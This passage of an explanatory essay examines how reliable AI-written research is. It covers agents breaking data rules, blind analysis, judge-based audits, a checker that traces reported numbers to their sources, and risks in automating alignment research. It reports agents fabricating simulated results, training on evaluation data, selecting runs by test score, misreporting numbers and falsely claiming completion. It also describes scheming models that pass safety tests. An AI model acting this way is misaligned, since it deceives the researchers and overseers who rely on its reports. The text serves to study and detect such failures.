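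Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked the code from every run, "not only suspicious ones". Ten runs broke the data rules. Five trained on the evaluation flights. The other five calculated some inputs from the whole batch of flights to be predicted, so each flight's prediction depended on which others were in the file.

The ten runs that broke a rule make up only 3 percent of the 312 runs in the study, but they include the seven highest scores. Removing them lowers the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. Someone who drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the one with the highest score would get a rule-breaking run about one time in five.

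None of these runs had seen the hidden flights, so the high scores were not simply false. But training on the evaluation file doubled a model's data, and the added data came from the same year as the hidden flights. This would have made a comparison with a model that obeyed the rules unfair, and a reader could not have told why from the score alone. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make no claim about what the agents intended.

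Checking only the runs with suspicious scores would not have been enough. A simple screen would flag any run that scored much better on the evaluation flights than on the hidden ones. On these data and those from a follow-up with a larger model, it would have missed two runs that trained on the evaluation file and rejected two that followed the rules.

The remedy was to check the runs before choosing among them. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected rule-breaking runs and then kept the best of three, the typical score rose by 0.008 over a single run. They chose using the evaluation flights and measured the gain on the hidden ones, so the improvement was real. But it was partly specific to that year, since the agents' programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code on flights from the following year.

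*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives another reason to be suspicious of top-scoring results. It examined 252 solutions to AI research tasks, each the best of three attempts by one model at one task. Most solutions combined established techniques, and human reviewers confirmed only three as new ideas. When agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a weakness in the evaluation than found a new method that worked.

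### A thousand experiments with uneven checking

In the invented example, the new method was really better than the baseline in 100 of 1,000 experiments, and researchers checked wins and losses equally hard. To see how much uneven checking could matter, suppose that 200 of the experiments have a bug, and that the bug makes the new method look better against the baseline in 50 of them and worse in the other 150.

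This example assumes, as before, that bugs are equally common in experiments on good and bad methods, that a bug that raises a method's score always produces a win and one that lowers it always produces a loss, and that chance plays no part. It also assumes that researchers who find a bug fix it and get the right answer, and that they report every win that remains.

Now suppose the researchers catch 80 percent of the bugs that lower results and 20 percent of the bugs that raise them. They fix 120 of the first kind and 10 of the second, or 130 in all. Of the 40 remaining bugs that raise results, 36 are in experiments on methods that are no better than the baseline, and each produces a false win. The 30 remaining bugs that lower results hide three real improvements, which leaves 97 true wins. So 36 of the 133 wins, or 27 percent, are false.

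If the same 130 catches were spread evenly, researchers would find 65 percent of each kind of bug. On average there would be about 16 false wins and 95 true ones, so 14 percent of the wins would be false. The researchers would have fixed as many bugs, but half as many of their reported successes would be wrong.

In general, if researchers catch a fraction r of the raising bugs and a fraction l of the lowering bugs, then:

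false wins = 45(1 − r)

true wins = 100 − 15(1 − l)

The formulas make it easy to try other rates, including the ones from the World Bank test:

| Checking | Raising bugs caught | Lowering bugs caught | False share of reported wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| World Bank rates | 7.8% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Much harder after losses | 20% | 80% | 27% |
| Even, with the same 130 catches | 65% | 65% | 14% |

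The World Bank row is only a rough match, because it treats a win as the expected result and a loss as the unexpected one. It still shows that the 1.4-point gap in Ferman and Finamor's result hardly matters, since more than 90 percent of errors get through anyway. If people caught the same number of bugs, but at equal rates for wins and losses, the false share would still be 32 percent. Uneven checking does serious damage only when people catch many of the bugs behind losses and few of those behind wins, and nobody has measured a gap as large as the one between 20 and 80 percent.

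Even an honest researcher might check the losses first, although the wins are more likely to have a bug. In the example, before any checking, 50 of the 130 wins (38 percent) have a bug, compared with 150 of the 870 losses (17 percent). Someone with time to check only a few experiments should start with the wins.

Suppose the inventor of a method believes that 900 of the 1,000 methods are really better, because their own ideas usually are. They would then expect about 65 percent of the losses but only 6 percent of the wins to have a bug, so it would be rational to debug the losses and leave the wins alone. Honest researchers can therefore end up checking wins less than losses because they overestimate how often their ideas work.

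### Hiding the answer until the checks are finished

Physicists have a remedy called blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have finished checking the work.

One common method is a secret offset. If the measured value is m, a program adds a constant c that nobody on the team knows and displays only m + c. The team can still compare two ways of processing the data, because c cancels:

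(m₁ + c) − (m₂ + c) = m₁ − m₂

When a hidden offset c is added to the result, physicists can see that a change in the code moved it by 0.3, but not whether it moved towards the value they hoped for. They therefore have to judge the change on other grounds. Once they agree that the analysis is finished, they freeze it, reveal c and publish the result. In searches for rare particles, they may instead hide the part of the data where the particle would appear and develop the analysis on the rest.

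The teams running the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors allowed a few people to insert fake signals in secret. In September 2010 a promising signal appeared, and the teams spent months analysing it and wrote a paper. In March 2011 they learned that it was one of the fakes. Everyone had known that a signal might be fake, so they had a good reason to look for faults in a result that most of them must have wanted to be real.

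A machine-learning researcher could use secret offsets too. In the chest-scan experiment, a separate program would hold the labels for the validation and test scans and calculate all the scores. It would draw one secret number between −5 and +5 for the new method and another for the baseline, and add each method's number to every score it displayed for that method.

The researcher could still tune each method, because all of its scores would have the same offset and the best setting would still score highest. But they couldn't tell which method was ahead. If the screen showed 91 for the new method and 86 for the baseline, the new method might actually be leading by ten points or losing by three. The researcher would tune the baseline without knowing whether it had already lost, so they would have no welcome result to protect or disappointing one to explain away.

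Before seeing the real scores, the researcher would commit to the code, the number of seeds and the rule for combining the scores from those seeds. The program would then remove the offsets once. If the researcher found a bug after that, they could correct it but would have to report both results. These rules would also prevent them from quietly choosing the best of ten runs.

A researcher with the labels on their own computer could easily look at them, so blinding human researchers depends on their discipline or on a colleague who keeps the labels. Blinding is easier to enforce with an AI agent, because whoever sets up the experiment decides which files the agent can read.

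Blinding can hide strange scores, which are often the only clue that something is wrong. If a leak gives a model a score of 100 percent, an offset could turn that into a believable 96. The program should therefore raise an alarm when the true score falls outside a range the researcher set in advance. Tests with a known answer, such as training on shuffled labels, can run without offsets.

Losing these clues could make blinding counterproductive. Suppose blinded researchers in the invented example catch only 20 percent of both kinds of bug, because no disappointing score prompts them to keep looking. The false share would be 29 percent, slightly worse than with lopsided checking. They would have to catch a little over a quarter of all bugs for blinding to lower the false share. So a blinded researcher also needs a list of checks to complete whatever the score. Ferman and Finamor suggest that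 journals could encourage more checking by requiring authors to publish their code or have someone review it first.

### Welcome and unwelcome theorems

Proof assistants don't need blinding, at least for the proof itself, because the kernel applies the same rules whether a proof confirms a conjecture the mathematician has long believed or refutes it.

Once Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians may well stop looking for mistakes, but the kernel has already checked every step, including those the author never thought to question. A machine-learning researcher who stops looking after getting a pleasing score, such as 87 percent, may have checked nothing else.

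Lean users can still be too easily satisfied with what they have proved. If a wrong definition makes a theorem trivial, the proof may go through on the first attempt, and the author may just be glad it was easy. If the wrong definition makes the theorem false, the author will get stuck and eventually have to reread the definition. An error in the statement that makes a theorem easier to prove is therefore like a bug that raises a model's score. Hiding whether the kernel accepted the proof until the author has reread the statement would remove the temptation to stop early.

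## What audits of AI-written research find and miss

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. An AI-written paper about an experiment needs an audit, in which somebody compares the paper with what the AI agent did. In one respect this is easier than auditing a human researcher, because an agent usually leaves its code, output files and a log of the commands it ran.

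Since 2025, several research groups have used these records to count the flaws in AI-written papers. They mostly had another AI model, called a judge, do the reading. Their counts therefore depend on both how often agents make mistakes and how reliably the judge notices them.

### Scores from experiments that never ran

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops. On ten of them, it tested the experimental work of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results from invented or placeholder data instead of a real run.

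The abstract gives this as 80 percent of cases. The sample was only ten hand-picked tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. The model is also long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

The logs show that when the agent's program crashed or software was missing, the agent often wrote code to simulate results and carried on, even when explicitly told not to fabricate anything. Chen and colleagues suspect it had learned to prioritize output that looked finished over output that was correct.

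Human reviewers caught some of these cases because the numbers looked odd. One pointed out that random sampling should score about 0.5, while the paper reported 0.65. If the agent had simulated a score of 0.51 instead, the reviewer would have had nothing to object to. The AI judge found more cases because it also inspected the code and logs.

### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on harder work. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed fifteen follow-up studies to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-up studies. Nine agents attempted all fifteen with no time limit, and each submitted a paper with its code and logs.

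GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then judged the submissions against a long list of criteria in three gates. The first gate covers integrity, including whether the reported numbers trace back to the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. The second covers whether the required files are there, and the third whether the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. The agents had all the conditions in advance.

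A submission passes a gate only if it meets every criterion in it. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity gate, one passed the second gate and none passed the third. All 21 came from three agents:

| Agent | Met every integrity criterion | Met at least 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
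| The other six agents | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Lee and colleagues describe the other 114 submissions as not honest. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent never completed. Many submissions had more than one fault.

The judge's "not honest" verdicts usually reflected less serious problems than the label suggests. Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke the verdicts down by criterion. Criteria on whether the paper matched the code failed 52 percent of the time, while those on whether the agent had typed results directly into its code failed only 1 percent. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

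A paper with nine seeds instead of ten may reach a sound conclusion, but it fails the integrity gate just as a paper with invented data does. Some other faults matter more. The judge found that 23 submissions had used held-out data during development, which can inflate a score, and that 15 had misreported the baseline's results. Those faults could easily make a method that lost to the baseline appear to beat it.

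### Agents checking their own work

The agents failed to catch most of these mistakes in their own work. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs, and in 58 the agent had accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan. The second program therefore reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

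Comparator avoids this problem for Lean by having the reader write the theorem in a separate file. An agent's completeness check needs the same separation, so the list of required experiments must come from the plan. Otherwise, the check cannot detect an experiment that is missing from both the list and the results.

Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and found that longer runs met no larger share of the criteria than shorter ones.

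### Four faults on an invented task

These audits show how often a judge finds fault with agents' work, but the judge may be wrong. To find out whether agents make a particular mistake, researchers can set up an experiment where they know what the correct procedure should produce.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) checks two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, choosing metrics that make the results look good, and using test scores to decide which experiment to report.

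The researchers invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it before. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they knew how difficult each dataset was and which labels were wrong.

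To test for the first fault, the researchers made twenty datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and asked the agents to choose four. The agents could see a "best previous score" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 percent of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers removed the scores, this share fell to 18 percent, about what random choice would give.

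In 82 percent of the runs in which it chose datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, although the researchers shuffled the list every time. It showed no preference for easy datasets.

Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by flipping 20 or 30 percent of the test labels at random. A model that learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so it should score about 80 or 70 percent. A score well above that suggests that the model has seen the test labels or that the agent has changed the test.

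Neither agent had trained on the test labels, but The AI Scientist v2 scored 97 percent or more in four of its twenty runs, above the limit of 80 or 70 percent. The code showed that it had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and the finished paper did not always mention this.

Agent Laboratory made similar changes in two runs and disclosed neither. One run scored 71 percent, above the limit of 70, which prompted the researchers to look at its code. The other scored 66 percent, so its score was not suspicious.

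To test for the third fault, the researchers invented two metrics. One gives extra weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. Neither metric is better in general. The researchers could lower either score by flipping the labels of the rows that counted most towards it. An agent looking for flattering numbers would then report the score they had not lowered.

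The audit found no evidence that either agent did this deliberately. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the instructions listed the metrics. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whichever metric looked better. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead, such as the standard F1 score.

Both agents clearly had the fourth fault. Each has an automatic step that compares finished experiments and picks one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment.

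| Experiment chosen, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst of the five | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst experiment nearly half the time because that experiment now had the highest test score. This is the same mistake as reporting the best of ten runs, except that the designers had built it into the agent. A user could get an inflated result without asking for one or knowing that the agent had selected it.

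### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could find the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Some faults were too rare in the agents' own work, so the researchers planted them. To plant a leak, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash audited every project under two conditions. In one, it had only the finished paper, the task description and instructions on what to look for. In the other, it also had the logs and code. In the table, "caught" is the share of faulty projects it flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects it flagged.

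| Fault | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: false alarms | Paper alone: accuracy | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: false alarms | With logs and code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 57.5% | 87% | 42% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 45.5% | 83% | 22% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 49.0% | 76% | 29% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 53.5% | 67% | 27% | 70.0% |

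Half the projects were faulty, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Given only the paper, the AI auditor did about that well overall. It did slightly worse on leakage, flagging sound projects more often than leaky ones.

That result reflects the limits of papers more than the limits of the auditor. Luo and colleagues describe planting the leak by changing the code and logs, but they don't mention changing the paper, so the paper probably contained little evidence of it. The leak was also crude, since it put test data in the training set. An auditor who can read the code should notice that fairly easily, but would probably do worse at noticing a patient who appears in both sets under different names.

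The false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test. Suppose 10 of 100 papers have a leak, and an auditor with the logs and code performs as it did in the test. It would flag about 8 of the 10 leaky papers and about 20 of the 90 sound ones. Somebody would have to investigate all 28 warnings, and only about three in ten would be correct.

Other tests also suggest that AI reviewers miss most errors. On SPOT, a 2025 benchmark by Son and colleagues of 83 published papers with 91 known serious errors, the best model found about 21 percent of the errors. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's best may find a much larger share. FabScore, a more recent effort to detect fabrication, found that AI reviewers missed over 85 percent of the fabrications it detected. That figure excludes any fabrications that FabScore itself missed.

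Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of any AI-written paper. Their results support this, since all four kinds of fault were easier to catch with these materials. But even with a complete record of the runs, the auditor still missed a third of the projects that had selected experiments by test score.

### Tracing each number to its source

A narrower check can be more reliable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to trace each number in an AI-written paper to the experiment reported as its source. It uses no language model and always gives the same result for the same files. For experimental papers, it is the closest equivalent so far to a proof assistant's kernel, although it covers only one step of the work.

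To learn what kinds of wrong numbers the program would encounter, two researchers labelled 256 numbers by hand from submissions to *Into the Unknown*. Of these, 211 were results, and the rest were settings or other numbers. The agents' files supported 158 of the results. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six were not in the files.

One paper credited its proposed method with the baseline's score of 0.9992. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds.

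The obvious way to check a paper's numbers is to search the files for each one. This can't catch a misattributed number, because that number is in the files. It often misses invented numbers too. Suppose an agent has saved 5,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its paper gives results to three decimal places. There are about 1,000 possible results, so each appears in the files about five times on average. The chance that an invented result is missing from the files is about e⁻⁵, or less than 1 percent.

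In the hand-labelled samples, a simple search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately made numbers wrong, it accepted 88 percent of them.

Their checker also looks at the words around each number. Suppose the chest-scan paper reports 87.30 percent accuracy for the new method on the test scans. The checker first searches the result files for any value that rounds to 87.30 percent, such as 0.8730. It ignores the paper and the agent's notes and code, because a number written there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.

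It then compares the words in the sentence with the words in the label attached to each matching value:

score = shared words / (√(all different words) × √(words in the sentence))

Here the sentence has five useful words: "new", "method", "accuracy", "test" and "scans". If the value's label is `results/new_method/test_accuracy`, it shares four of those words, and the sentence and label together contain six different words. The score is 4 / (√6 × √5), or about 0.73. A running time of 87.30 seconds would score zero if its label shared no words with the sentence. The checker requires at least 0.12.

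It also repeats the search with ten decoys, nearby wrong numbers such as 87.28 and 87.32, and certifies the paper's number only if that number scores higher than every decoy. Without this step, almost any number could look well supported in a folder with many similar results.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and the files supported 78 of those 85, or 92 percent. The result was similar on submissions that the researchers had set aside until the checker's rules were final, where 27 of 29 certified numbers were right.

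The checker can still make the mistake it was designed to prevent. If the only 0.8730 in the chest-scan files belonged to the baseline, under the label `results/baseline/test_accuracy`, that label would share two words with the sentence and score about 0.34. This is well above the threshold, so the checker would certify the number unless a decoy scored as well.

The 92 percent figure also depends on what share of the paper's numbers are supported. The checker certified 78 of the 158 supported numbers and 7 of the 53 unsupported ones. At the same rates, a paper with 30 supported numbers and 70 unsupported ones would get about 15 correct certificates and 9 wrong ones, so just over 60 percent of its certificates would be correct.

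### What a certificate leaves open

The checker certifies only about 23 percent of the results in a typical submission. The lack of a certificate is weak evidence against a number, because the files supported 57 percent of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72 percent in the other. Often the checker had found the right value but didn't certify it because the sentence reported several numbers and so shared too few words with the value's label.

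| | Lean's kernel | The provenance checker |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A complete proof | A number, the words around it and the result files |
| What it accepts | Nearly all valid proofs, given enough time and memory | About a third of supported numbers |
| What acceptance means | The proof is valid, unless the kernel has a bug | The number probably came from the stated experiment |
| What rejection means | The proof as written does not work | A person should look |
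| What it cannot check | Whether the theorem says what its author meant | Whether the experiment was sound |

The last row matters most for the comparison with proofs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that the checker certifies provenance, not correctness. Like a cryptographic proof of training, it would accept a score inflated by a data leak.

A checker that traces each number in a paper to its source would probably certify some of the invented results in *MLR-Bench*. An agent that simulates a score usually runs a program to do it. If that program saves the score under a sensible label, the checker will find a source for the paper's number, but it can't tell that the program never trained a model.

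An AI model can cover more of the paper than the checker can, but it accepts more mistakes. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human labellers had seen, it accepted 95 percent of the supported numbers and 36 percent of the unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 13 percent of the unsupported ones. The two worked best together. On numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were right.

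The checker also showed that the benchmark's judge examines little of each paper. The checker processed 99 of the 135 submissions, which reported an average of about 147 numbers each, but the judge had only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers.

The judge gave Claude Opus 5.5's submissions high marks for integrity, but the checker could certify only 14 percent of their numbers, compared with 76 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly, that the judge looked mainly at those, and that many of the other numbers were hard to trace. They would need a larger hand-labelled sample from that agent to be sure.

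Agents could avoid most of this trouble by having a program fill in the paper's tables directly from labelled result files instead of retyping the results. A baseline score then couldn't end up in the new method's row through a copying mistake. The program could still have a bug, but people could test it once and use it for many papers.

### The same papers with a different judge

The figure of 21 passes out of 135 comes from a single AI judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. The first judge had passed six of the 30 on integrity. The second judge passed twelve, including seven that the first had failed, and failed one that the first had passed.

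The second judge was more lenient, and using it could raise the headline pass rate considerably. It passed 7 of the 24 submissions that the first judge had failed, and 5 of the 6 that the first had passed. At those rates it would pass about 51 of all 135 submissions, or 38 percent, compared with 16 percent for the first judge. Because the sample is so small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75. The second judge still failed 18 of these 30 submissions, so the conclusion that integrity failures are common does not depend on the stricter judge.

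The finding that no submission passed all three gates is more robust, but it also depends slightly on the judge. In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues had both models grade each of 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra never passed a submission through all three gates. Opus 5.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on one submission, so it must have passed that submission at least once.

Small differences in strictness have large effects because a submission has to meet every integrity criterion, and there are about 18 of them on average. If a judge wrongly fails a sound submission on each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, then:

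chance of passing = (1 − p)¹⁸

If the judge's chance p of wrongly failing a criterion is 2 percent, a sound submission passes about 70 percent of the time, but at 5 percent this drops to about 40 percent. A judge can therefore be right about nearly every criterion and still fail most sound papers. The benchmark reduces random mistakes by taking a majority vote over four gradings, but this does not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

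A judge may also favour work by its own model. GPT-6 Astra was both the official judge and the agent with the most passes. Favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because Opus 5.5 also gave OpenAI's agents the best integrity marks. Compared with the official judge, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Judges do not always agree even on which agent is better. Chen and colleagues had two models score papers by The AI Scientist v2 and by their own system, MLR-Agent, on the same ten tasks. The judges gave these average overall scores out of 10:

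| Judge | The AI Scientist v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average of the two | 4.25 | 3.95 |

The averages make the two systems look about equally good, but neither judge rated them that way. MLR-Agent had used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its experiments, so the Claude judge may have favoured its own model's work, though one comparison on ten tasks isn't enough to establish that.

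Comparing AI judges with human experts would help settle which is right, but the comparisons so far are incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that an AI judge's scores differed from a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' scores differed from each other. This is a modest standard, since reviewers of the same paper often disagree, and the scores were for general qualities such as clarity and novelty.

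Lee and colleagues asked scientists to read AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, then compared the scientists' comments with the judge's verdicts. The verdicts matched all 41 comments on whether a paper had met its goal and 83 percent of the comments about major weaknesses that the judge's criteria covered.

But the researchers did not ask the scientists to compare the papers with the logs, so this provides little evidence about the integrity gate. They also treated the scientists' criticisms as the standard. A judge that failed every submission on every criterion would have agreed with all the criticisms, so the comparison can't show how often the judge fails sound work.

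In the 30 submissions that both judges graded, they disagreed on 438 criteria. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not try to settle which judge was right. To do that, people would have to check the disputed criteria against the code and logs.

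## How far automated AI research can be trusted

Even if people settled every criterion on which the two AI judges disagreed, they would only learn whether each paper matched its code and logs. Readers also want to know whether they can act on the conclusion. That question matters most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A leading proposal for aligning systems far more capable than people is to hand more and more of this research to AI agents.

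Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, think AI agents could produce convincing alignment research with errors that nobody notices. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that this could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system by mistake, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

### How honest agents could mislead

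In one plan for automating AI research, human researchers and many copies of an AI agent study the agent's successor before its release to determine whether it is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They combine all their evidence into one estimate of the probability that it is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next model. One wrong estimate could therefore put an untrustworthy agent to work on all later models.

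Bowkis and colleagues call a research task crisp if somebody can verify the result and experts reliably agree on what is correct. They call a task fuzzy if there is no clear standard, as when a researcher has to say what a paper implies. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus, but make systematic errors on others.

A safety assessment depends on judgments that people tend to get wrong. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they test weaker models or ask the powerful one questions meant to reveal dishonesty. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the real danger from the results.

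Human researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot. One reason is that developers train agents partly on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose a set of papers has 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next set of papers looks like this:

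| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers catch | Errors reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |

With these invented figures, the training does some good, because reviewers miss 17 errors instead of 26. But the share of errors they catch falls from about three in four to about one in three. A manager who saw the number of caught errors fall from 74 to 9 would think the agent had improved much more than it had. The result could be worse if the agent learned to make its errors look right.

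Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, a name that could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Mathematicians have seen unfamiliar errors too. Mohammed Abouzaid is on the team behind First Proof, a project that tests AI models on research mathematics. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he says one is tempted to react to some answers with "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

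The errors are also likely to be correlated, because copies of the same model share their training. Suppose ten papers each describe a test that always clears a safe model and clears a scheming one a third of the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how the model works, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every model passes every test. A scheming model would then pass all ten tests slightly more than 10 percent of the time. A reader who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model was scheming should still put the chance at about 9 percent after reading ten papers that each report a pass, even if every paper reports its own experiment correctly.

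The direct evidence for this is still limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. But the developers caught those failures, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They worry about what happens as agents take on work that is harder to verify. They have no data on whether more errors survive review in AI-written papers than in human-written ones.

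### Whether experiment code is easy to judge

Bowkis and colleagues cite proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment as examples of crisp tasks. The second example is doubtful because experiment code can contain silent bugs.

Experts agree about most silent bugs once somebody points them out. If an agent used the test labels to choose image features, hardly any statistician would defend it. But somebody has to find the bug first, and scikit-learn's own tests missed at least one of the harmful bugs that Leotta and colleagues planted. Experiment code therefore meets only half of the definition, because experts agree on what is correct but can't easily verify that a particular program is.

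This makes the argument of Bowkis and colleagues stronger. If experiment code were easy to judge, human approval would at least teach agents to run sound experiments, and most remaining errors would be in how they interpret the results. But if a leak raises a score and the reviewer likes the score, training rewards the leak. Bowkis and colleagues come close to saying this when they note that tasks which look crisp contain many judgment calls, such as how to build a test environment. Their badly named test file is also a fault in an experiment's code.

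Silent bugs are still easier to catch than errors in fuzzy judgments. A researcher can shuffle the labels, plant a known answer or ask someone else to rewrite the pipeline. If the two versions give different results, at least one of them differs from the description in the paper, and someone can look for the difference. There is no comparable way to find out how well an honesty test on a small model predicts the behavior of a much larger one.

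### Which mistakes come to light anyway

Most machine-learning research tries to make models more capable, and false results in this work tend to be exposed when somebody uses them. Suppose an agent reports that a change to the training recipe cuts computing costs by 5 percent, and a company adopts the change for a larger model. If the saving came from a bug or a lucky random seed, the larger run will not be cheaper. Bowkis and colleagues accept that capabilities research has this advantage, because researchers can train a model, measure it, change something and repeat.

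Reusing results protects people best against large false gains that they test one at a time. If a company adopts twenty small changes together and its next model is somewhat better, it won't know which changes did nothing. Reuse doesn't expose an error in the benchmark if everyone keeps measuring with it. Agents can also waste a lot of work before anybody finds out, as they did on one of the tasks that Shi and colleagues studied.

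Some safety claims get the same protection. If a developer says that a filter stops a model from answering dangerous questions, outsiders will try to get past the filter as soon as the model is public, and they may disprove a false claim within a day. But a false claim that a model isn't scheming could survive months of ordinary use, because a scheming model would have strong reason to behave well until it had a chance to do something serious, and by then it may be too late to correct the mistake.

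If agents wrongly report that a model is scheming, the company has a strong reason to look for a bug, because the finding would delay a valuable product. It has less reason to look for one if they wrongly report that the model is safe, because that is the result it wanted.

Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that machine-learning experiments are easy to repeat. An agent can rerun a small experiment overnight with twenty new seeds, which would expose most wins that were due to luck. This is a good check on claims such as "method A beats method B on this benchmark by two points". But rerunning the same code repeats any bugs in it, and the largest training runs cost too much to repeat at all. Rerunning a safety test can show that the model passes it reliably, but not whether it passes because it recognises the test.

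AI systems can also read every line of an agent's logs, which few people would have the patience to do. Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor catches many more faults with the logs and code than with the paper alone. It can check how many seeds the agent ran, which data it used and whether the run finished. It is less likely to notice a missing test, because the log has no entry for a test that nobody thought to run. If developers trained the auditor and the agent on the same kind of approval, the auditor may also accept errors that the agent learned to leave in.

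These replies are least useful for safety claims because each depends on comparing the research with something people can observe, such as the cost of a larger run or a record of commands. People can't observe what a model would do in a situation too dangerous to create, even if logs show that it passed 400 honesty tests.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Or they could split a hard judgment into smaller questions that people can answer, for instance by having two AI systems debate the weak points of an argument. Neither remedy yet has a good way to combine correlated evidence. They suggest testing such methods on finished research, whose results people already know, that is too recent for the agent to have seen in training.

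### Three kinds of AI-written research

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The manuscripts report full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

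About 42 percent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, so readers mainly need to check the formal statements. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that these statements matched the original problems.

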